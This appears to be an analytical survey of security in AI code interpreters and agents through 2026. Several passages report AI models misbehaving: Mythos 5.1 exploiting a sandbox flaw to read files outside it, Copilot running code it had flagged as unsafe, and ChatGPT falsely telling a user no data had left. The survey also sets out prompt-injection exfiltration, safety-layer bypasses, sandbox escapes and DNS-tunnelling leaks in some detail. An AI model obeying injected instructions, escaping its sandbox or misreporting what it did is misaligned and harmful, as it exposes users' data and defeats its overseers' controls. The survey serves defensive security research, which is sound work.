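Reporting the first two columns together is a clear improvement on the interpreter tests of 2024, because it shows that these models did not reach their refusal rates by refusing everything that mentioned security. The sample is small, however, and the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 in Claude Code amounts to about four of the 61 malicious requests. The averages also don't show how the failures are distributed. Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse in 59 of 610 runs, which could mean that it nearly always fails to refuse six of the requests or that it occasionally fails to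 refuse several dozen. In the second case, an attacker could get past a refusal by repeating the request.

Opus 5 refused least often in Claude Code and most often when operating a computer. Willingness to refuse evidently does not carry over reliably from one setting to another, so neither column is a safe guide to how Claude behaves with the code interpreter in its chat product. The harm also differs, because malware written in Claude Code does its damage on somebody else's machine, where Anthropic's containers cannot stop it. Preventing that damage therefore depends more on the model refusing.

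Newer models have not steadily become stricter. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more requests that it should have accepted. In late September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate and refused malicious requests at the lowest. Bhatt and colleagues had described this trade-off two years earlier, and developers still seem to be choosing how to balance the two.

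Anthropic ran all of these tests without the safeguards it applies in production. The public version, Fable 5.1, has classifiers that can block a dangerous exchange even when the model would have complied. Users should therefore see more refusals than the table shows. Anthropic says it has accepted a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 and that the classifiers will continue to block some harmless work.

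A refusal rate also covers only harmful actions that users request. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. A test that counts refusals of malicious requests would miss this kind of behaviour when it occurs during an innocent task.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether an agent actually causes damage. Each test gives a coding agent a harmless task, edited slightly so that the instructions are vague or leave a decision to the agent, but never request anything harmful. After the agent finishes, a hidden program checks the sandbox for a particular kind of damage, for instance to a named file or service. A model helps vet the test cases beforehand, including whether the hidden program checks for the right thing, but the verdict on the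 agent depends on the state of the machine. With a similar check, the CyberSecEval prompts could have distinguished attempted escapes from successful ones.

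## Instructions hidden in files, tool results and memory

Most refusal tests put the harmful request in the user's message, but in an indirect prompt injection it comes from text written by a third party. If the model has no tools, this text can do little more than distort its answer. A model with a code interpreter can also follow the injected request by opening the user's files, picking out the valuable parts and acting on them.

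### The 2023 demonstration

In 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported on Twitter that a web page could make ChatGPT send out files that a user had uploaded. Avram Piltch reproduced the attack in the Tom's Hardware article *ChatGPT's New Code Interpreter Has Giant Security Hole*. Piltch uploaded a file containing a fake password, then gave ChatGPT the address of a web page he had written. The page contained a weather forecast and instructions to collect the contents of uploaded files and send them to Piltch's server. ChatGPT summarised the forecast and sent the password to the server. The attack also worked on a spreadsheet uploaded for analysis.

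Piltch tried variations over several days, and they worked often but not always. In some sessions ChatGPT would not load the page, and in others it replied that it was not allowed to transmit file data this way. Sometimes it produced a link that sent the data only if the user clicked it. Piltch gives no counts, so a success rate cannot be calculated. The inconsistency suggests that the protection came from the model's judgement in each session, since a fixed rule would have blocked the same thing every time.

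The container probably worked as designed, although the headline attributes the leak to Code Interpreter. It stored the files and let the model read them. OpenAI had blocked the container's direct internet access, so the data presumably left through ChatGPT's browsing feature or the user's browser. The boundary between the web page and the model failed, because ChatGPT followed a stranger's text as if the user had typed it.

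Piltch argued that an attacker could plant the instructions on a trusted site, for instance in the comments, so the attack could work even if few people would paste in the address of a hostile page. Two years later the security company Tenable did this on blogs it had set up for the purpose.

### Injections that outlast the page

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes seven weaknesses in ChatGPT. Three let an attacker get hostile instructions into the system, and the other four make those instructions more useful to the attacker.

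| Finding | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Injection through a trusted site | ChatGPT's browsing model followed instructions in a blog comment |
| Injection through search | A hostile page could reach a user who had only asked a question |
| Injection through a link | Clicking a prepared link submitted the attacker's prompt automatically |
| Bypass of the link filter | The filter trusted a well-known site whose links could forward visitors elsewhere |
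| Conversation injection | One model's output carried instructions to another |
| Hidden content | A display bug kept the injected text out of the user's sight |
| Memory injection | Injected text changed what ChatGPT stored about the user |

OpenAI had a sensible defence against hostile web pages. According to Tenable, ChatGPT opened pages through a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories or conversation. A hostile page could take over SearchGPT but could not get private data from it. However, SearchGPT's answer then became part of the conversation, which ChatGPT read before its next reply. Tenable got SearchGPT to end an answer with new instructions, and ChatGPT followed them despite SearchGPT's isolation.

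Memory injection can last much longer than conversation injection, which ends with the conversation. ChatGPT can save notes about a user and consult them in every later chat. Tenable used injected text to add a note that made ChatGPT leak private information with each reply, even in new sessions. To stop the leak, the user would have to find and delete the note. Discarding the container after each session would not remove it, because the memory feature is designed to carry information between sessions.

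Tenable reported all seven issues to OpenAI and worked with the company to fix some of them. Several still worked in ChatGPT 5 at publication, though the article's summary gives the impression that all of them did. Its screenshots show three of the four complete attacks running on ChatGPT 5 and the fourth, the memory attack, on the older ChatGPT 4o. None of the four attacks used the code interpreter, and the data at risk was chat history and stored memories.

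Microsoft Copilot has had a similar problem. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported on CoSnitch, a chain of flaws found by the security company Varonis. The attack combined malicious links with lasting changes to Copilot's memory and could leak sensitive data. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers, and according to its advisory, customers don't need to do anything.

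### Hidden text that reached Copilot's interpreter

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), from the security company Rubrik, describes the clearest case of an injection that used a code interpreter. The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of Copilot that works with a company's email and documents. The attack began when a user asked Copilot about a document containing hidden instructions. These led Copilot to run code that escaped from a sandbox without network access and opened a channel to the attacker. The attacker could then type prompts into the victim's Copilot session, read the complete answers and decide what to ask next.

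Lahav calls this remote prompt execution. In the 2023 demonstration, the attacker had to write every instruction in advance and guess what the victim's files would contain. With ChatMate, an attacker could look around first and adapt, and the victim did not have to do anything after the original question.

Copilot had a safety layer that refused to run programs that seemed to be exploring their environment, but Lahav got the same programs through by presenting them as a harmless task. In rare cases Copilot examined the concealed code first and declined to run it, but this happened too rarely to stop an attacker who could try again. That left the sandbox as the main protection, and it also had a flaw.

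Lahav presents ChatMate as the first publicly documented attack of its kind, but this claim is fairly narrow. Varonis had already published Reprompt, in which a server sent Copilot follow-up instructions based on its earlier answers, and Lahav acknowledges that the two attacks are closely related. Reprompt relied on internet access that Microsoft had deliberately given Copilot, while ChatMate broke out of the sandbox to create its own connection.

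Rubrik found the flaw in February 2026 and Microsoft patched it by mid-March, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (2026). Its catalogue entry, CVE-2026-32193, lists a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Joe Hladik, head of Rubrik's research team, said in the same report that the technique could apply to other assistants. That is plausible because many assistants combine a document reader with an interpreter, but an attacker would need to find a flaw in each one's sandbox.

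After the patch, Simonovich (2026) announced in *ReLeak* on 3 December 2026 three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that all three began with an email containing hidden instructions. Even if the victim never opened the email, Copilot read it while looking for material relevant to an ordinary work question, then followed the instructions.

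One of the three attacks used the code interpreter to send data to an outside server, even though Microsoft had designed the sandbox to have no network access. Microsoft patched that flaw on 17 September and the other two in November. The researchers' company, Cato Networks, knew of no affected customers. According to Faisal, Microsoft's defences against prompt injection stopped none of the three attacks. The patches blocked particular routes for sending data out, but Copilot still has to read email from strangers.

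The same team had disclosed EchoLeak, an earlier attack on Copilot, in June 2025. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison wrote that similar thefts had already appeared in "a dozen different products".

### How CIBER measures an attack

*CIBER*, released in February 2026, supplies the success rates that these demonstrations lack. Its researchers, from two Chinese universities, took 25 risky scenarios from an existing dataset called RedCode and prepared 30 test cases for each. The scenarios include listing sensitive files and deleting files. The researchers delivered every case through four channels:

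- **Direct request:** the attacker's instruction appears in the user's message.
- **Tool result:** the attacker tampers with the code the interpreter is about to run or with the output it returns.
- **False history:** the attacker adds invented earlier turns in which the assistant carried out a harmful request and received praise for it.
- **Planted system instruction:** the attacker adds a hidden rule to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. A trigger word in a later message activates the rule.

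The tests used two open-source interpreters. OpenInterpreter gives a model direct, unfiltered access to a computer's command line. OpenCodeInterpreter scans code for forbidden commands, then runs it in a sandbox. The researchers paired OpenInterpreter with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, and OpenCodeInterpreter with three small models trained for it. They also connected GPT-3.5-Turbo to OpenCodeInterpreter to compare one model on both interpreters.

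Each of these seven pairings received 3,000 tests in plain language, 21,000 in total. The six original pairings also received versions that described the code step by step and versions that supplied the code itself. These added 36,000 tests, for a total of 57,000.

*CIBER* scores each attack on both what happened inside the container and what the model wrote. After each test, a program checks for damage, for example by comparing files with their earlier contents or looking at running processes. The attack scores 3 if the program finds the intended effect, whatever the model said. It scores 1 if the model went along with the attack but the program found no effect, and 0 if neither happened. A test based only on the model's words would miss attacks where the model apologises, says it cannot help and runs the code anyway.

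The method works better for sabotage, such as deleting a file, than for theft, because reading a file usually changes nothing on the machine. Under the published formula, a program that only displayed a password file could score 1, which counts as a failed attempt. Yet *CIBER* reports high success rates for reading sensitive files, so its checks for those scenarios presumably cover more than changes to the machine.

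### Success by channel

The average success rates below come from the plain-language tests. The last column excludes OpenCodeInterpreter, which greatly changes the averages for two of the channels.

| Channel | All seven pairings | OpenInterpreter only |
|---|---|---|
| False history | 73.3% | 76.6% |
| Tool result | 71.8% | 65.5% |
| Direct request | 59.4% | 64.7% |
| Planted system instruction | 20.3% | 33.9% |

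The researchers conclude that attacks through tool results and conversation history are much more effective than direct requests, because the interpreters treat those channels as trusted. The evidence is good for attacks that use false conversation history. Inventing a precedent raised the success rate on both interpreters, by about 12 percentage points on OpenInterpreter.

The evidence for tool results is weaker. On OpenCodeInterpreter, the attack replaced the model's code with the attacker's just before it ran, so the model had no chance to refuse. One of the small models had identical results in all three phrasings, with 75.7% of attacks succeeding and 16.5% rejected, which is what you would expect if the model played no part. On OpenInterpreter, the attacker's text appeared in the output for the model to read, as it would in a real prompt injection. Attacks through tool results succeeded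 about as often there as direct requests (65.5% versus 64.7%).

Even a tie is a bad result, because it means these models were about as likely to carry out a harmful instruction from a tool as one from the user, although a tool's output should have no authority to give instructions.

The 20.3% average for planted system instructions understates the risk for GPT-4o, which responded to the trigger 86.3% of the time and was successfully attacked in 59.3% of its tests. The three small models lowered the average with rates between 0% and 2.4%, mainly because they hardly ever responded to the trigger. A model that follows instructions better can also be more likely to follow an attacker's instructions. This matters for custom GPTs because their makers also supply standing instructions.

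*CIBER* argues that more capable models can be more vulnerable to direct requests too, because GPT-4o failed 70.3% of those tests and GPT-3.5-Turbo failed 67.5%. Each figure comes from 750 tests, so chance could easily produce that gap. GPT-5-mini, the newest of the three models, had the lowest attack success rate on every channel.

Phrasing also affected how often attacks succeeded. Across the six original pairings, the success rate was 62.5% when the prompt described the code step by step, 55.6% when it made a plain request and 48.4% when it supplied the code. A filter that looks for forbidden commands will miss a description that contains none. With direct requests, the small models on OpenCodeInterpreter rejected about 37% of prompts containing code but only 15% of those describing it. Lahav exploited a similar weakness in Copilot, whose safety layer judged a program by its apparent purpose.

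The interpreters tended to block commands that delete files but allow commands that read sensitive ones. A data analysis tool routinely has to read files, so a harmful read looks much like normal work. The 2023 attack only needed the interpreter to read uploaded files.

### One model on two interpreters

Testing GPT-3.5-Turbo on both interpreters gives some idea of how much protection the software around a model can add.

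| Channel | Success on OpenInterpreter | Success on OpenCodeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|
| False history | 87.1% | 66.9% |
| Tool result | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| Direct request | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Planted system instruction | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 60.0% |

*CIBER* describes OpenCodeInterpreter's design as a "safety floor", mainly because of the 20.2-point drop for false history. That is a large improvement, but the average fell by only 3.2 points and results worsened in two of the four channels. The rise for tool results is small enough to be chance and comes from comparing two different attack methods, but the rise for planted instructions is harder to dismiss.

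OpenCodeInterpreter's scan for forbidden commands seems the most likely cause of the improvement on false history. Recorded rejections on this channel rose from 0% to 14.9%, which would account for most of the improvement. The researchers instead credit OpenCodeInterpreter's isolated processes, which they say separate the code from the poisoned conversation. This is doubtful, since isolating a process does not change what the model has read. The adapter they had to write to connect GPT-3.5-Turbo to OpenCodeInterpreter may also have affected the results.

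### What a refusal rate leaves out

Attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded in 48.0% of tests, averaged over the four channels, and *CIBER* recorded a refusal in 22.5%. The scoring system counts the remaining 29.5% as failed attempts. Checking the container helps because someone who saw only the refusal rate might assume that the other 77.5% of attacks had worked.

Refusal rates can also be a misleading way to compare systems. One of the small models on OpenCodeInterpreter had a refusal rate of 10.8%, less than half of GPT-5-mini's, but attacks on it succeeded 51.4% of the time, only 3.4 percentage points more often than attacks on GPT-5-mini.

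However, the label "attempted but failed" doesn't fit all of the 29.5%. About half of it comes from the planted instructions, where 58.6% of tests ended in neither success nor refusal. The trigger took effect in only 45.1% of those tests, so in many cases the attack never began. Without that channel, GPT-5-mini's figures are 59.4% success, 20.7% refusal and 19.9% neither. The overall success rate of 48.0% therefore understates how vulnerable the model was to the other three channels.

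The refusal figures have a similar problem, because they seem to include code that the interpreter blocked. GPT-3.5-Turbo's refusal rate was 1.1% on OpenInterpreter and 12.4% on OpenCodeInterpreter. A developer who wants to replace the model needs to know whether the model or the interpreter stopped the attack, though a buyer choosing between two products may not care.

### How far the results apply to ChatGPT and Copilot

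*CIBER* did not test a hosted commercial product, and the models it tested were small or, by the end of 2026, old. Its percentages are therefore not estimates of how often an attack on a current product would work.

The benchmark also lets the attacker edit the system prompt, rewrite the conversation or replace code on its way to the container. Someone who emails a spreadsheet to a ChatGPT user normally can't do any of these. Tenable's findings make the false conversation history somewhat more realistic, since text from a web page did end up in ChatGPT's conversation and memory. But *CIBER* tested only invented exchanges in which the assistant misbehaved, which are different from a saved note about a user.

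Some of the 25 scenarios, such as weak encryption and biased code, are not really attacks on a user, because an interpreter might write such code without harming the machine or exposing anyone's data. Models seldom refused these, so including them probably makes the average success rate higher than it would be for theft and sabotage alone.

The researchers propose three defences. The first is a separate model that assesses the intention behind a request before the interpreter writes any code. It should catch plain-language attacks that a scan for forbidden commands misses, but Lahav used a disguised attack to get past Copilot's safety layer, which also assessed intention.

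They also suggest that the system cryptographically sign each genuine turn of a conversation so that it can detect invented ones. This would stop the false histories in *CIBER*, but it would not have stopped Tenable's conversation injection. SearchGPT really did write the text that misled ChatGPT, so the signature would have been valid.

The most promising proposal is to label all content from outside tools as untrusted and require a further check, such as human approval, before it can influence code. This could have interrupted the 2023 attack before ChatGPT collected the files, but it would also interrupt much legitimate work. When a sales manager uploads a supplier's spreadsheet, even the column names are untrusted, and the model needs them to write its program. A manager who has to approve every step may soon start approving them without checking. The system could ask only about suspicious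 steps, but then it would again have to judge which ones are suspicious.

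## The wall between the container and the host machine

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but a user who has already approved a great many could miss a rare dangerous one. The barrier around the container therefore has to hold even when a prompt injection has manipulated the model and nobody is paying attention.

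### How isolation works

Programs make system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, get memory and send network traffic. The kernel fully controls the machine, so an attacker who exploits a kernel bug can take over everything else on it.

In an ordinary container, the kernel gives a group of processes its own view of the files, users and network, and limits what the group can use. All the containers on the machine still share the host's kernel. One exploitable bug in that kernel, or one carelessly granted permission, can be enough for code to escape the container.

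gVisor puts a substitute kernel in between. This is a program that intercepts the container's system calls, handles them itself and makes a restricted set of calls to the host. An attacker would normally have to break the substitute first and then find a second flaw in the part of the host it can still reach. The extra layer costs some speed, though not much for this kind of product. *Caging the Agents*, a 2026 design for AI agents in healthcare, puts the delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds spent waiting for the model, according to *Caging the Agents* (2026).

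A virtual machine has its own kernel. Code that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. MicroVMs, like the one behind ChatGPT Work, are virtual machines.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products on one physical machine, using each product's default settings. It ran 28 checks for host details that code inside the sandbox could read, and counted how many of 14 system features associated with past attacks the code could reach.

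| Product | Isolation | Host details exposed (of 28) | Risky features reachable (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| daytona | Ordinary container | 10 | 11 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 2 | 5 |
| arrakis | MicroVM | 1 | 12 |
| e2b | MicroVM | 0 | 7 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 0 | 11 |

The number of exposed details correlates closely with the type of isolation. Most of daytona's leaks happen because the container shares a kernel with the host and can therefore read much of the kernel's information about the machine. The leaked details included the serial numbers of the host's disks, which an attacker could use to work out whether two sessions had run on the same hardware.

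The last column is harder to compare across types. In a microVM, most of the 14 features belong to the virtual machine's own kernel, so an attacker who abused one would gain control of the virtual machine, not the host. Arrakis's score of 12 therefore doesn't mean it is weaker than daytona. Daytona is also a poor stand-in for ordinary containers, because it runs its containers in a mode that switches off Docker's usual system call filter.

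Slow updates can undermine a good design. Developers of the underlying isolation software generally had fixes ready when a flaw became public, but the products built on it took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt them. The self-hosted version of e2b had gone 399 days without updating its default microVM software. Outsiders can't see which version e2b's own hosted service runs, and ChatGPT users are in much the same position. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also left out attacks by one customer on another, which are a central concern for a company running millions of people's code.

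*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task of the UK AI Security Institute's container benchmark. The tasks all contained known weaknesses added on purpose. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance the paper cites, says an ordinary container is generally not a strong security boundary on its own. It recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with further restrictions inside the virtual machine.

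### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI was using gVisor in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its researchers ran thousands of model-written programs in a gVisor sandbox to see whether they worked, noting that the intent behind such programs could be unknown. That was a research set-up, so it is weak evidence about the product OpenAI released two years later.

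OpenAI's current developer guide, *Code Interpreter*, describes the container as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine" without naming the technology. Containers and virtual machines are different, and the phrase could mean a microVM or a container inside a virtual machine, or loosely describe gVisor. In 2024, Willison quoted OpenAI's bounty rules, which mentioned a 2016 kernel. That would fit gVisor, which reports an invented kernel version, but ChatGPT may not use the same set-up as the developer service.

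Park found in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities* that Canvas, ChatGPT's editor for documents and code, ran Python in the user's browser rather than on OpenAI's machines. It used WebAssembly, a format for running programs within a web page. The browser prevents the program from accessing the rest of the computer's memory. Canvas allowed internet access, but the container used for data analysis did not, so testing one would have revealed little about the other.

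Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Claude's chat product runs code in a gVisor container on isolated servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. Before launch, its engineers concentrated on the network settings and internal services they had built around gVisor, on the view that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself." Anthropic's later experience supports this view. It reports that gVisor and the hypervisors in its products have been dependable, but that its own software for filtering network traffic failed. This is a company's account of its own systems, but disclosing an embarrassing failure makes it more credible.

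### What SandboxEval checks

Rabin and colleagues at UL Research Institutes wrote 51 small Python programs that each try something a sandbox might need to prevent. Nineteen look for information about the system and its files, 17 check whether code can alter files or permissions, eight try to communicate with the outside world, and seven test dangerous operations such as exhausting the disk or shutting down the machine. The researchers had also asked Code Llama models to write tests, but most were unusable.

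The suite ran on one installation of Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff is hard to break because it runs untrusted code under gVisor as an ordinary user, blocks nearly all network traffic, limits time and memory, and supplies data as read-only copies.

All eight attempts at outside communication failed on Dyff and succeeded on a researcher's laptop, as did attempts to restart or shut down the machine. These results are a good argument against running a model's code directly on a personal computer, but the comparison is between a carefully protected server and a laptop with no sandbox. It also doesn't show how much of the protection came from gVisor, since the network policy would have blocked the traffic in an ordinary container too.

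The most useful finding was that the container's environment variables, the settings programs inherit when they start, leaked keys and internal network addresses. Rabin and colleagues reviewed whether the container needed them. A key left inside a container can be useful to an attacker even if the attacker never breaks out to the host machine.

For many of the riskier tests, Rabin and colleagues checked whether the code had permission to do something without doing it. This was prudent, but they acknowledge that these checks only indicate risk. More importantly, the suite doesn't attack gVisor or the host's kernel. A good result shows that the operators configured the sandbox as they intended, but not whether a skilled attacker could break it. The tests also did not cover ChatGPT or any other chat product.

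### A poorly isolated hosted interpreter

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that had many of the faults SandboxEval tests for. The IBM researchers tested two unnamed products in 2025. One let customers build chatbots and give them a Python interpreter, which ran in a container on the provider's servers.

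The container had unrestricted internet access, little filtering of system calls and access to sensitive resources on the host. It also held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files persisted from one container to the next, creating a risk that one customer could read another's files. This is worse than the overlap a ChatGPT user noticed in 2023, when only the user's own files appeared in a second conversation.

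The model identified one of the researchers' programs as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. A refusal would have made little difference, because a debugging feature let customers run code without going through the model.

The other product was an assistant that fixed bugs in customers' code. Eykholt and colleagues got control of its container through text in a bug report, and found that the container could reach cloud storage holding copies of other repositories registered with the service. Because the container already had permission to fetch those copies, an attacker could have read another customer's code without exploiting the host's kernel, and a microVM with the same permission would not have prevented this.

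The developers had assumed their cloud systems were secure enough because they had already hosted ordinary applications on them, which run code written by their owners. But these products ran whatever code a stranger could persuade the model to write.

### Uploaded documents and background programs

The spreadsheet that caused an error in ChatGPT in June 2024 also affected software outside the container. According to Park's reconstruction, the container's web server passed on the error in a form that OpenAI's server could not interpret, so the user got no answer. OpenAI's software apparently relied on the container to send well-formed replies, which is risky because the container runs untrusted code.

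Park infers much of this from the outside, and the paper offers several possible causes for the original error. Park found in December that ChatGPT handled the same file properly, but quotes no statement from OpenAI, so the error could have been fixed at any point in the previous six months.

The background program that changed links in uploaded documents exploited a different assumption, that everything running in a user's session is working for that user. The container could not distinguish a program the user wanted from one that an injected instruction had left running. The program could tamper with every Word or Excel file the user uploaded during the session. Park reports no response from OpenAI. The company might not have considered this a flaw, since its bounty rules exclude code that stays inside the sandbox.

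A microVM would not have prevented the attack, because the document and the hostile program would both have been inside it. Starting a new container for each task would separate them, but the user would lose the saved variables and files that make a long analysis convenient.

Park also found that, within the container, the user's code ran under a restricted account and only the administrator account could open the web server's folder. Park argues that an attacker could still tamper with the modules the server loads or the messages it exchanges, but does not demonstrate this.

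### Administrator rights and real escapes

If such an attack gave someone administrator (root) rights inside the container, they could read the web server's code and interfere with the session. Those rights alone would not give them control of the host.

Gaining full administrator rights (root) inside a sandbox can be a step towards escaping to the host, but it is not itself an escape. The difference is clearest in a virtual machine. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, arrakis and microsandbox both gave code root by default, yet they exposed only one host detail between them. Anthropic designed the virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, so that two of its six main protections would still work if the agent became root inside. Root is more worrying in an ordinary container, because it can give an attacker access to more of the kernel that the container shares with the host.

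Park and Figueroa both explored ChatGPT's container at length, and neither reported running code or reading files on the host. Eykholt and colleagues found that a hosted interpreter could reach resources on its host, but did not name the product or report taking over the machine.

Lahav's ChatMate attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot comes closest to compromising the host, since it escaped the sandbox of a major hosted product. But it gave the attacker control of one victim's session, whereas control of the host could have exposed every customer whose code was running there. These cases do not settle whether anyone has taken control of such a host.

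### Coding agents on the user's own machine

In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven ways past the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) explains that in most cases the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it, so the agent seldom had to break the sandbox directly.

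This works because some files in a software project determine which programs the editor starts and when. The sandbox let the agent change files in the project folder on the assumption that this could not affect the rest of the computer. The editor, which ran outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions, treated those files as if a person had written them.

The other failures were more conventional. One sandbox blocked only a list of forbidden operations, and the list was incomplete. One tool approved a command based on its harmless-sounding name, without checking what its options could do. Several agents could also send requests to a powerful background service that did work for them outside the sandbox.

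Cohen and colleagues list five of the seven problems as fixed. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but lowered their priority because an attacker would first have to get the user to trust a malicious project. This seems a modest obstacle, since developers often open strangers' projects. Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handover between programs, which may explain its emphasis, but the vendors' fixes support the findings.

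These results provide little evidence about the strength of gVisor or of OpenAI's servers. In a hosted interpreter, the barrier protects the provider and its other customers, and the container holds only what the user has uploaded or connected. On a developer's laptop, the barrier protects the user's files, passwords and access to company systems, and dozens of ordinary programs may be reading the folder where the agent works. The hosted product has a weaker version of the same problem, because users who open one of Park's altered documents are trusting a file written inside the sandbox.

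Sandboxes also vary in how much of a local agent they cover. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts the commands the agent runs, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that the agent's file tools and some add-ons still run directly on the user's machine. To confine those too, users have to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and shares only chosen folders with it. But in July 2026 researchers showed that Cowork could escape the virtual machine and reach files on a Mac (Fadilpašić, 2026, *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*). Anthropic only partially mitigated the problem. The hypervisor may not have failed, because a shared folder deliberately gives the virtual machine access to part of the host. Anthropic had warned that a shortcut inside such a folder can lead outside it if the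 software checks the path too early.

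## Routes by which data can leave the container

Code can steal a user's files by sending them out of the container, even if it never reaches the host machine. The network rules are supposed to prevent this. In August 2026, when the hosting company Vercel invited hackers to attack its own sandbox product, it said that agents running untrusted code "only need one network path the security model failed to account for".

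### What the container may contact

Providers usually control outbound traffic with an allowlist, which blocks every destination not on it. In Vercel's product, a developer lists the domains a sandbox may reach, and a firewall blocks the rest. An empty list would be safest but would make a code interpreter much less useful, because an analysis may need a package (software published by others) that the provider did not install in advance.

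Vercel lets developers change the network rules during a job. They can open the network to install packages, close it before running untrusted code, and reopen it to deliver the results once the user approves. This suits a program whose steps the developer knows beforehand. In a chat, however, a user may upload a supplier's spreadsheet and later ask for a chart that needs a new package, when the container already holds untrusted material.

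OpenAI restricted the container's network access but allowed standing exceptions. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found in January that Python and other user code could not make web requests. Package installers could fetch software, but only through internal services OpenAI had set up for this. ChatGPT also had a separate download tool that could save a public file from the web into the container.

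An attacker might try to leak private data by having ChatGPT use the download tool to request a web address that contains the data. Willison tried a harmless version of this, and the tool refused because the address had not previously appeared in the conversation. ChatGPT's web browsing tool was a little more permissive, accepting a short invented address but blocking a longer one that contained earlier prompts. Willison thought the arrangement was probably safe, but wondered whether an experienced security researcher could get around it.

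When Willison published those results on 26 January, the container very probably had a leak that none of the tests would have revealed.

### Name lookups that carried data

Computers find each other by numerical address, so a program must look up the address for a website's name before contacting the site. The Domain Name System (DNS) handles these lookups. If no nearby server has the answer, the request is passed on until it reaches a server run by the name's owner, who therefore sees what the program looked up. An attacker who owns a domain can receive data hidden in the names that a program looks up, and can hide instructions in the replies. Security researchers call this DNS tunnelling.

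Researchers at the security company Check Point reported in *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) that ChatGPT's container blocked ordinary connections but allowed DNS lookups to reach the public internet. They used these lookups to send parts of a conversation to their own server. Depending on the attacker's instructions, the leak could include the user's messages, text from uploaded files, or ChatGPT's conclusions about them.

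Each DNS lookup can carry only a little data, but this limit protects less against a model than against ordinary malware. A model can reduce a forty-page contract to the two sentences an attacker wants, which a few lookups can carry.

The attack began with a single malicious prompt, after which every new message in the chat could leak. A victim might copy the prompt from one of the many sites that offer ready-made prompts for getting better results. Check Point Research suggests that an attacker could also advertise the prompt as a trick for unlocking paid features, since a user who expects a hack will not be surprised by unreadable text. The attacker could instead build the instructions into a custom GPT, which the victim would only have to use. Makers of custom GPTs are not supposed to see other people's conversations with those GPTs.

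The researchers built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms, and asked for help interpreting the results. The GPT gave an ordinary-looking medical assessment. Meanwhile, the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the assessment.

When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT confidently answered that it had not and that the file was stored in a secure internal location. This was false, but it matched how OpenAI had designed the system. According to Check Point Research, the model treated the container as unable to send data out, so it did not flag the lookups as a transfer to resist or ask the user about. The approval dialog that normally appears before an Action sends data to an outside service did not appear, because the data did not leave through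 an Action. The user could check only by asking the model, which could not observe the network.

The channel also worked in the other direction. The researchers could send commands to the container and get the results back, and neither the commands nor the results appeared in the chat or passed through the model's safety checks. An attacker could therefore use the channel to run code in the user's session.

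OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already identified the underlying problem internally, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. This is some evidence that its internal testing works, but it doesn't show how long the channel was open before then or whether anyone else found it. Check Point Research mentions no attacks on real users. It demonstrated the leak but gives no success rate.

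### A package service shared by separate accounts

*The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, by Alexey Bukhteyev (Check Point Research, 8 September 2026), describes another leak, which used the exception for installing packages.

OpenAI supplied packages to its containers through an internal copy of Artifactory, a program for storing and distributing software. Containers belonging to different accounts could not contact each other, but they could all contact this service. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, a container could attach a label containing text or other data to a stored item, and any other container could read it. The researchers wrote a label from one account and read it from another moments later. When they had too much data for one label, they split it across several.

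In January, Willison had found settings for an Artifactory service, including a login with the username "reader". If this was the same service, the username suggests that OpenAI expected containers to fetch packages but not to write anything.

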